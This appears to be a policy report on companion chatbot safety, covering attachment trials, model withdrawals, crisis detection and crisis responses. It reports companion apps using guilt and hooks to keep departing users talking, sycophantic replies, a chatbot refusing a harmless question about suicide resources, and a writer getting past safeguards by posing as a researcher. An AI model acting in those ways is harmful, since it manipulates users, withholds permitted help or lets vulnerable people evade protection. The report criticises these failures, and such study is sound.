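Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour more sharply by adding a "steering vector" to an open model, Llama 3.1. The vector adjusts the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder by a chosen amount. The warmest version joked, claimed to have experiences and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and participants used the chatbot for five to ten minutes every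 weekday for four weeks.

People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness at parting, on a 100-point scale, and 6 points more desire for AI companionship in future. They felt better straight after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who talked to the distant versions.

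The researchers were most worried about people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. It appeared in 23% of participants. The researchers estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, and one more for every 11 when warm chatbots were combined with emotional conversations. These figures describe trends in a few weekly and daily ratings and don't measure harms such as lost sleep or lost friends, so they are closer to a measure of attachment than of emotional dependence.

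Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest level, which seems to have put people off. When the researchers scored 100 existing models on the same scale, the typical 2025 release was a little less warm than the level where attachment peaked. Making such a model slightly warmer would probably make users more attached.

Other trials mostly found small effects or none. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to use a version of a chatbot or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People given the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version, but spent no less time with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which 183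 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

These results count against the claim that a companion chatbot makes the average adult dependent within a month. They provide much less evidence about a small group who might be badly affected, people who chat for four hours a night, or children, because the main trials enrolled adults who talked for a few minutes a day.

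### What the chatbot says when a user leaves

Some apps try to keep people talking when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app answered with a manipulative message. Some messages used guilt ("You're leaving already?"), some offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hadn't seen, and some role-played physically holding the user back.

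The researchers then tried the same tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or because the message made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, so the company may lose customers by keeping them in the chat longer.

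A user trying to cut down has to get past this message every night, although staying ten minutes longer is not dependence. The heaviest users may see the message most often. In the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest conversations.

Discouraging users from ending a conversation is one of the easiest faults to find and fix. When a user says "I should go," a good reply is "Good night, I hope the interview goes well," rather than "Already? I was just about to tell you something." The one exception is a goodbye that may mean the user is thinking of suicide, when the chatbot must not simply say goodbye back.

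### Less lonely tonight, no less lonely next year

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely. In experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues, chatting with a companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to a person and better than YouTube or video games, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The benefits may last for months. Hedrih (2025) describes a Chinese study of severely lonely students in which those who talked to Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months, and improved more than students who received standard psychological support.

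A companion chatbot's effect on users depends largely on what it replaces. It may well be better than an evening of videos but still a poor substitute for a classmate. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal.

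Studies over a full year are less encouraging. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for twelve months. According to PsyPost, people who felt more isolated in one survey used chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated in the next survey. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found only the link from loneliness to later chatbot use, and they urged caution.

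Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The indirect links between engagement and well-being, through social time, were tiny, at around 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured all three at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

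A companion chatbot can comfort users in the short term and harm them in the long term. Suppose a woman talks to her companion after bad days at work, and each time she goes to bed calmer than she would have otherwise. On some of those evenings she would have rung her sister, and after a year of fewer calls the two of them are less close and she is lonelier, even though every conversation helped. For a man with nobody to ring, the same conversations wouldn't replace any calls. Some users may also feel better and become dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more problematic use.

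Heavy users may be lonelier because lonely people use the chatbot more, so the correlation alone does not show that the chatbot made them lonely. Suppose 200 of an app's 1,000 users were lonely before they installed it. If 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users, 60 of the 140 heavy users (43%) will be lonely, compared with 140 of the 860 lighter users (16%). Heavy users would be more than twice as likely to be lonely even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A break-up or a move to a new city could also cause both the loneliness and the long chats. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change how much people use a chatbot and measure whether their loneliness changes.

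### Whether breaks and time limits help

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. The researchers paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and another to do so for one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked friends or family for help they would normally have got from a chatbot.

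Their mood and general well-being did not improve, though, and 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical work, so the trial did not test giving up a companion. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which could have distorted the result. How much time people normally spent with AI made no difference to how much they benefited, which weakens the case for aiming limits at heavy users.

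Two weeks without AI is also very different from a pop-up that suggests a break. OpenAI added such reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, but no published trial seems to show whether they shorten chats or prevent dependence.

Evidence from other products suggests that limits on use work better when users set them than when they are imposed. In a trial published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let smartphone users set their own daily limits on distracting apps, and use of those apps fell by about 16%. David Zendle and colleagues found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell after China restricted minors' playing time in 2019, although their data did not separate minors from adults.

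An operator could reasonably let adult users set limits on their own use that they can't override in the moment. It must apply the legal limits for minors regardless. Nobody knows how well either kind of limit works for companion chatbots, so the operator should measure whether people who reach a limit move to another app.

### What a pilot can measure before release

To be useful, a pilot needs to run for at least four weeks, with participants similar to the expected users and a comparison group. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who started out very lonely or dependent had lower scores by the end, but Fang and colleagues pointed out that extreme scores tend to move towards the average on their own. Without a comparison group, a company that gave its companion to lonely people and found them less lonely a month later would have little evidence that the companion had helped.

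Giving the other group no chatbot shows whether the product helps or harms users. To find out what the persona and notifications do, the team can instead give that group a plainer version without them. If the team can run only one comparison, it should probably use the plainer version, because the result shows what to change.

The size of the pilot limits how small an effect it can detect. A common rule is that each group needs about 16/*d*² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. An effect of 0.2, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, requires 400 people per group, or 500 if a fifth drop out. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600, or 2,000 at the same dropout rate. Adjusting for participants' starting scores can reduce these numbers.

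Averages also hide rare harm. If the product made 1% of users worse by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, and the team would need about 160,000 people per group to detect the change. The team should therefore also look at extremes, such as the share of people in each group who chat for more than three hours a day, are regularly active between midnight and 5 a.m., or say they tried to cut down and failed. Comparing these shares between groups is fair because people were assigned to versions at random. Comparing heavy and light users within a group would bring back the problem that people choose how much they use the product.

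The farewell test is much easier to run. The team can end several hundred long conversations with different versions of "I should go", including some where the user says she has been trying to use the app less, and count the replies that use guilt, hooks or pleading to keep her talking. The system prompt is quick to change, so there's little excuse for releasing a product that does this in anywhere near 37% of farewells.

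Other effects will appear only after release. A pilot can't reproduce three years of shared history, an audience that turns out younger than expected, or a slow drift away from friends. For example, the participants in Suh and colleagues' study had completed five weeks of assigned emotional AI use a year earlier, which made them more attached but produced no measurable rise in dependence. After launch, the operator can keep a small random group of consenting adult users on the plainer version and survey both groups every few months. It can also watch for people whose use shifts from practical tasks to managing their feelings, which Suh and colleagues suggest as a warning sign, though that means classifying private conversations.

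### When the companion changes or disappears

A company that encourages attachment should know before launch how it will end the relationship, since most products eventually change or close. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a platform altered or withdrew a companion. Users received no adequate warning in 20 of them and no practical help from the company in 22.

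Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without announcing it, under pressure from regulators. The companions kept their names and faces, but many users felt that a different person had replaced their partner. Research by De Freitas and others, which Do and colleagues cite, found mourning and worse mental health among users. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

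OpenAI made a similar mistake in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Some users saw GPT-4o as a particular individual. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) addressed the lost companion by name and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." After users protested, OpenAI brought the model back for paying users, then retired it in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts a researcher's warning that people can end up fighting the withdrawal of a model this good at responding to feelings. Such resistance is a safety problem in itself, because a company may need to quickly withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

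To estimate the harm, Do and colleagues ran classifiers over about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from around 19 of the disruptions. In a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when the change took effect. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, though the margin of error included no change. The rise in suicidal expression was much larger when users lost something central to the relationship, and the rise in loneliness was larger when the company gave no practical help.

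These figures measure distress in posts rather than in individual users. Upset users post more after a change, while contented ones may stay silent, so the average post can become more distressed even if no individual does. A classifier may also mistake grief for suicide risk in a post such as "I can't go on without her", written about a deleted character. Operators should still take the finding seriously, because some users who write such posts may be suicidal.

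Half of the 30 changes were for safety or legal reasons, so an exit plan can't consist of a promise never to change anything. It should cover at least the following:

- Notice. Users learn what will change, when and why, at least several weeks ahead unless the product is dangerous. Soulmate, a companion app that closed, gave about one week.
- An overlap. The old version stays available for a while beside the new one, so that people can finish conversations and say goodbye.
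- Something to keep. Users can download their conversations and the description of their character. Inflection offered exports when it moved its chatbot Pi towards business customers. The makers of Moxie, a companion robot for children, released software to keep its basic functions working.
- Help. The operator shows crisis contacts with the announcement and has extra trained staff available in the first days, when distress seems to peak.
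- Money and data. Subscribers get refunds, and the company sets aside enough to run the service through the notice period. It also decides in advance what happens to users' conversations if it runs out of money.

Some of these measures conflict with safety. Users can restart an exported character on a service with weaker protections. If a model has been encouraging users to hurt themselves, the operator can't keep it running for sentimental reasons and should withdraw it at once, then focus on helping users.

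### Whether adults may choose such attachments

Many people with AI partners understand what they are doing. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, describes members who celebrate engagements to their companions and wear real rings. A housebound man of 60 who looks forward to talking to his simulated wife every evening may be happier for it, and it isn't obvious that a safety team should interfere. People also devote themselves to pets, novels and distant celebrities. Some researchers argue that even intensive chatbot use should not count as a disorder without evidence of lost control, distress or damage to a person's life.

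That argument is right about attachment, and it rules out treating every user who grows fond of a chatbot as a patient. It is less convincing as a defence of how companies build these products. Someone who stays because the chatbot made him feel guilty hasn't freely chosen to stay. The product can also partly create the user's preference for it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people want more AI companionship. Users also agree to a companion that the company can change overnight, which few people would accept in any other relationship they cared about.

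An operator can respect a user's choice and still make it easier to reverse. It can start adults on a moderately friendly setting and let them ask for more warmth. A month later, it can send a message outside the conversation, not in the character's voice, asking whether they are happy with how much time they spend with the chatbot and offering to make it less warm.

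## How to recognise a user in crisis

How will the operator know that a user may be suicidal, self-harming or in another mental health emergency? An adequate answer lists the states the system looks for, with examples of each, and explains which part of the system checks conversations and when. It gives the share of real cases the system misses and the share of its alerts that are false, measured separately for each language and age group the product serves. It also states who may read a flagged conversation and how long the operator keeps the flag.

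### From a wish not to wake up to a plan

Clinicians distinguish several states that call for different degrees of urgency. The sample messages below are invented:

| State | What it means | What a user might write |
|---|---|---|
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | Hurting oneself without wanting to die | "I hurt myself again last night, but I don't want to die." |
| Passive ideation | Wishing to be dead without thinking of acting | "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up." |
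| Active ideation | Thinking about killing oneself | "I keep thinking about ending my life." |
| Planning | Having a method or a time in mind | "I've decided. It'll be on Friday." |
| An attempt under way | Having already acted | "I've done it. Please don't tell anyone." |

People who injure themselves without suicidal intent often do it to relieve acute emotional pain. This is not just a mild form of suicidal thinking, but it still raises concern because past self-injury and past suicide attempts are the most reliable signs of future risk, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz's 2026 primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

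The best-known tool for ordering these states is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Kelly Posner and colleagues described in 2011. It has five levels of suicidal thinking:

1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of killing oneself, with no method in mind
3. thoughts that include a method, but no intention of acting
4. some intention of acting, but no detailed plan
5. a detailed plan and the intention of carrying it out

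The scale records behaviour separately, including preparations, interrupted attempts and actual attempts. In the short version, an interviewer asks about method, intention and plan only if the person has had thoughts of killing themselves, but asks everyone about past behaviour.

Planning matters because people who plan suicide are much more likely to attempt it. In a survey of nearly 85,000 adults in 17 countries, published in 2008, Matthew Nock and colleagues found that among people who had ever seriously considered suicide, 56% of those who had made a plan had also made an attempt, compared with 15% of those who had never made a plan. If a user names a day, the operator also learns how little time there may be. But 15% is far too high for a system to wait for a plan before it responds.

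Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can also move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. A system needs to update its rating of a user as the conversation continues, because a rating made only at the start will soon be wrong.

Hawaii's law and the State of California's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) both require "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal ideation, although Tobey and colleagues single out Hawaii's for this requirement. The phrase does not specify a method. The Columbia scale is an obvious candidate, but researchers tested it on people who were answering its questions. Those tests don't show that a program can reliably infer "level 3" from a chat about homework. A chatbot that asked the scale's questions would be closer to the tested method, though people may answer a program differently from a nurse.

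### Psychosis, eating disorders and threats to others

Several of the twelve state companion laws cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence to others, as well as suicide and self-harm, according to Tobey and colleagues. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. An operator can't identify repeated signs unless its system keeps a record of earlier alerts.

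Mental health crises look very different from one another in text. A person with psychosis may believe that strangers are putting thoughts into his head, and someone in a manic episode may sound delighted. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. A classifier that looks for sadness would miss this user, and OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might also miss the danger and encourage him by responding with curiosity.

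Eating disorders are hard to detect from a single message. A question about the calories in an apple is usually harmless, but it becomes worrying if the same user has asked twenty such questions since breakfast and says she feels dizzy.

Threats to others differ mostly in how the operator may respond. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to someone else. The company doesn't require the user to have named a target, a means and a time, because a dangerous person may leave these out.

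A team should measure the chatbot's error rates separately for each type of crisis. A single "crisis" score could look excellent because the chatbot recognises nearly all explicit talk of suicide, even if it misses most users with mania.

### How detection works

Suppose a man writes on Sunday that his wife has left and he can't see the point of carrying on. On Thursday he starts a new conversation and asks for help selling his guitars. Thirty messages later, he wants to write instructions for whoever looks after his cat.

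A *message classifier* scores each message as it arrives. It is fast and uses little compute, so it can run on every message. It would probably flag Sunday's remark, but it would not flag a request for help with cat-care instructions.

A *conversation check* uses a larger, slower model to read the whole exchange. It might detect that the man is giving up things he loves. Running the check about every twenty messages, whatever the message classifier's scores, would cover conversations in which every message looks innocent. Those conversations would never be checked if an operator tried to save money by running it only after the classifier raised an alert.

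*Signals across sessions* are warning signs spread over separate conversations, such as one on Thursday and another on Sunday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a pattern of disordered eating may still go unnoticed.

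In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a note that wrongly records a plan could affect how the chatbot treats someone for days. New York's memory limit may also rule out such notes for minors.

*Human reviewers* can recognise a private joke or a song lyric that a program takes literally. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context and dismiss them or pass them on for closer investigation. When OpenAI introduced its trusted contact feature, it explained that people also review a case before the company alerts a parent or a trusted contact, an adult the user chose in advance.

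Human review may be too slow to help a user in danger. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. The automated steps therefore have to be good enough to start helping before anyone reads the conversation.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies more on automation. It reported in December 2025 that a classifier scans active conversations and triggers a banner with crisis contacts. According to its published protocol, when concerns reach it in other ways, such as through user reports, the company assesses how specific and imminent the risk is.

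### What detection misses

Many people in danger never use the word "suicide". Saltz and Leibowicz describe how feeling like a burden to others and feeling that one belongs nowhere can together lead to a wish to die. "They'd all manage fine without me" expresses both feelings without an alarming word. It is just as easy to see a crisis where there is none, since "this essay makes me want to die" usually expresses boredom.

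Slang for suicide changes quickly. Young people began writing "unalive" to get around social media filters, and a classifier trained before the word spread would not have recognised it. An operator can ask teenagers and crisis counsellors for new expressions every few months, but its list will always be somewhat out of date.

Languages other than English are a bigger gap. Saltz and Leibowicz deliberately limited their primer to English, and companies seem to have published few or no error rates by language. A team testing a classifier in Spanish, for example, should collect messages from native speakers, including the idioms and half-jokes in which people hint at despair, because translating its English test messages would only show how the classifier handles translated English.

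A user in crisis can easily hide it by claiming to be writing fiction or doing research. The writer Django Ellenhorn has described getting past a chatbot's safeguards while actively suicidal by telling it he was a student doing research and was not suicidal. Refusing to discuss suicide with novelists and students would be a poor solution, because most of them are telling the truth. Anthropic avoids having to guess by showing its banner for stories centred on suicide as well as for personal distress, and an unnecessary banner does a novelist little harm. The banner also appears for users who are worried about somebody else.

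A classifier can miss signs of risk spread over many messages if it receives only the most recent ones. For example, if it receives only the last twenty messages, a warning sign in the third is gone by the twenty-fourth. Adding a summary of the earlier conversation helps only if the summary includes the warning sign.

Even explicit statements don't always produce an alert. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had sometimes failed to block harmful content because its classifier underestimated the content's severity. In autumn 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert.

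OpenAI disputed the test. According to a Reuters story carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the company said alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. It said the only accounts that triggered alerts had accumulated weeks of sensitive conversations.

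Testers outside the company can't tell whether the classifier missed the messages, a reviewer dismissed them or the alert was never switched on, but the operator can if it records what happened at each step. The operator should also tell parents about any delay before alerts start working, since a mother who links her account to her child's after a frightening evening will assume that the alerts work that night.

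### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the best-known figures. The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in the conversations of 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. Some users fall into both groups, so the two shares of users can't be added to get a total.

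These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) combined the two figures to estimate a total of over 1.35 million people a week. That estimate assumes the share stayed the same after October, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer one. Anthropic has described its detection system but has not given any share of users.

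OpenAI based its estimates on written definitions of each kind of conversation, which outside clinicians reviewed, and on an initial analysis of real traffic. It warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved, and it published no error rates for them. Small errors can greatly distort estimates of anything this rare. If a measuring tool identifies 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others, a reported share of 0.15% means that the true share is about 0.11% and that a third of the users flagged were not at risk.

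The figure could also be too low. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people with passive suicidal ideation and people who only hint at their intentions. It probably doesn't apply well to other products. A companion app that attracts lonely people at night may have a much higher share of users in crisis than a general assistant that millions use for tasks like spreadsheets.

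From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, and the state will publish the data. These counts will be hard to compare because an operator with an oversensitive classifier will issue more referrals than a careless operator, even if both have the same number of users in danger.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 1,500 of a product's 1,000,000 weekly users (0.15%) are at risk. A classifier that detects 90% of them would find 1,350 and miss 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it would produce 9,985 false alerts. About one in eight of its 11,335 alerts would be correct.

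Most of the classifier's alerts are false because real cases are so rare, not because the classifier is bad. The filter for prohibited statements has the same problem. OpenAI compares it to medical tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The operator can move the threshold for an alert, just as it can move an age classifier's cut-off. The low and high rows use invented rates:

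| Threshold | At-risk users caught | Others cleared | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 95% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 1 in 35 |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 1 in 8 |
| High | 50% | 99.99% | 750 | 750 | 100 | 7 in 8 |

The right threshold for acting on signs of a crisis depends on the action. It should be low for a gentle question such as "Are you having thoughts of suicide?", because a user who was only complaining about an essay can say no and carry on. Asking does not seem to give people the idea, either. Tom Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked.

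A call to a parent or the police needs a high threshold because a false alarm could bring armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a short story, or reveal to a violent father what his daughter has been confiding. Even at the high threshold in the table, 100 households a week would get a call by mistake. That threshold also misses half of the people at risk, so an operator that used it for every kind of response would not even ask 750 of them a question.

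The operator can use both thresholds together. When a user's score passes the low threshold, the system asks the question, and the answer gives it much better evidence. A user who replies "yes, tonight" should immediately pass the high threshold. The next section covers what the operator does then.

A second check also makes human review practical. At ten minutes each, reading 11,335 alerts takes about 1,890 hours a week, or 47 full-time reviewers. At ChatGPT's size, it would take more than 42,000. If a conversation check first keeps 90% of the real alerts and discards 95% of the false ones, reviewers receive 1,215 real alerts and about 500 false ones, which seven people could handle. But the number of missed users rises from 150 to 285.

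Measuring how many at-risk users a classifier misses is the hardest part. The middle classifier leaves 150 people at risk among the 988,665 users it doesn't flag, so a reviewer who picked from these users at random would have to check about 6,600 to find one. A team can measure misses more efficiently by sampling users who scored just below the threshold and by having clinicians write difficult test messages. Any supplier that advertises 90% detection should be able to explain how it estimated the 10% its classifier misses.

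### What text can show about imminent risk

A "real" alert in the example means that the person is having suicidal thoughts or making plans, not that they are about to die. Clinicians are poor at predicting who is about to die, even when the patient is in the room. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

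Timing makes a crisis even harder to recognise. In a study published in 2009, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said they had first thought of suicide that day ten minutes or less before the attempt. A user's conversation with a chatbot could therefore seem calm fifteen minutes before an attempt.

A user's messages can show whether they talk about suicidal thoughts, what they say about them, whether they mention a plan or a time, and whether they are more hopeless than last week. Messages usually don't show past suicide attempts, whether the user has been drinking, or whether anyone else is at home. Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to a user's history of attempts, although it is the strongest predictor. Some clinicians doubt that anyone should sort people into risk levels at all, because a "low" label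 can make others less watchful of a person who soon acts on thoughts they never mentioned.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs "a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". Her view fits the evidence. A text classifier can give an operator good reason to ask more questions or bring in a trained person, but the operator should never treat a low score as proof that a user is safe.

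Still, a chatbot may have information that nobody else does. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist hadn't known that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend asked to see Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT persona called Harry, in which Sophie had described her suicidal thoughts.

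### The privacy of what users confide

The operator in the example scans the conversations of a million people to find 1,500 at risk. Many users confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will know. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots have no equivalent of the American medical privacy rules that protect patients. If users believe that mentioning suicide could bring the police, some will stop mentioning it, and those who most fear being forced into hospital may be the first to stop.

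The model already has to process every message to answer it, so a second program that scans the same words for signs of crisis on the same computers, and only changes the reply, reveals nothing to any person. Scanning becomes more intrusive when the operator stores a label such as "possible suicide risk", shows the conversation to an employee or tells somebody outside the company. A rule that allowed automatic scanning but restricted these later steps would preserve most of the benefit.

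That reply assumes the operator will use the data only for safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages, some sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Crisis review is separate, but users can't easily tell which kind of reader has seen their messages. A stored label can also leak, be disclosed in a divorce case or pass to a new owner if the company goes bankrupt.

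An operator can make its crisis scanning easier to trust by keeping crisis flags out of advertising and model training, deleting them after a fixed period and recording every time an employee opens a flagged conversation. It should also explain the scanning in plain words when a user signs up, including exactly when a person might read a conversation and when the operator would contact someone else. Some users will confide less after reading this, but a user who discovers the scanning only when her mother receives an alert may never again confide in a chatbot or in her mother.

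## How to respond to a user in crisis

What will the chatbot and its operator do when a user may be about to hurt or kill themselves? An adequate answer is a written crisis protocol that sets out each response, the signs that trigger it and who is responsible for it, including overnight. It includes clinician-approved wording and a recently tested list of crisis lines for every country the product serves. It also states when the operator will contact a parent, a friend or the emergency services without the user's agreement.

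### Seven responses in order of force

| Response | When to use it | What it needs on launch day | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that acknowledges and asks | Any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, however vague | Wording from clinicians, tested in each language | It may agree that things are hopeless, or keep the user from seeking help |
| Refusing harmful information | Any request for help with suicide or self-harm, including in fiction | Rules that separate dangerous details from ordinary questions | The user may feel rejected along with the request |
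| A crisis line on screen | Any mention of suicidal thoughts, and doubtful cases | Working numbers, opening hours and text options by country | A dead number can end the only attempt to get help |
| Direct connection to a counsellor | The user has a plan, or wants help but can't face calling | An agreement with a crisis service that has enough staff | The user may wait in a queue and then give up |
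| Human review | Signs of planning, or before the operator alerts anyone | Trained staff at all hours | It takes time, and a stranger reads the conversation |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Serious danger, probably soon | Confirmed contact details and advice for the recipient | It may expose the user to anger or abuse |
| A call to emergency services | An attempt is under way, or is imminent and nothing gentler will do | The user's location and the right local number | Police may use force, or a hospital may hold the user unwillingly |

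An operator can respond to a crisis in several ways at the same time. If a user plans to attempt suicide tonight, the chatbot should reply with care, give them a crisis line and offer a counsellor right away, while a reviewer reads the conversation. If the user has already made an attempt, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance before it asks anything else.

### What clinicians recommend in the reply

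A good reply to a user in crisis names the risk, expresses concern, encourages the user to seek help, gives a specific resource and invites the user to keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz report that four licensed mental health professionals set out these five behaviours for a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues. The six models in the study often did several of these, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open.

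Suppose a 19-year-old writes late at night, "My brother would be better off without me. I don't know why I'm telling you this." A poor reply would be, "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss this. Please contact a crisis line."

A better reply would be, "I'm glad you told me. That sounds like a lot to carry on your own. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If he says he sometimes does, but not tonight, the chatbot could continue, "Thank you for being honest with me. I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you, but you can use the button below to talk or text with a counsellor now. Is your brother at home? I can help you work out what to say to him."

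The better reply asks a direct question, so he can say something he has only hinted at, and gives him two ways to reach a person. A warm reply that did neither, such as "You'll always have me", could be more dangerous than the cold one because it would make the chatbot a substitute for his brother.

Skilled clinicians accept a patient's pain as real but gently question the beliefs that come with it. A sycophantic model may accept the pain without questioning the beliefs. If a user says his brother would be better off without him, the chatbot could ask why he thinks so, once it is clear that the user is safe for the moment.

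If the danger continues, clinicians help the person write a *safety plan*, which lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep away from anything they might use to hurt themselves. In a 2018 study of 1,640 patients at American emergency departments, Barbara Stanley and colleagues found that patients who made such a plan and received follow-up calls had about 45% fewer suicidal acts over six months than those who received usual care. Hospital staff made the plans and the calls, and the study did not assign patients at random, so a chatbot's version may not work as well.

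People who injure themselves without wanting to die need a somewhat different reply. Therapists acknowledge the relief that self-injury brings and teach other ways to cope, including slow breathing. An operator should ask a lawyer how much of this a chatbot can do with minors in California, since SB 1119 requires operators to prevent attempts to "treat" a child's mental health.

Refusals need the same care. Researchers at RAND found in 2025 that ChatGPT declined to answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, but that both ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how lethal different suicide methods are. Both errors could occur if a chatbot reacts to the topic of a question rather than to what the answer would let someone do.

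### Ending the conversation or staying in it

There is a reasonable case for ending the conversation when a user is in crisis. Safeguards weaken in long conversations, a chatbot has no clinical training, and a user who feels heard by a program may put off telling a person. Saltz and Leibowicz write that Google's approach in early 2026 was to direct users whose messages suggested suicide to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Their primer reproduces one reply in which a chatbot apologised, refused and gave only a web address.

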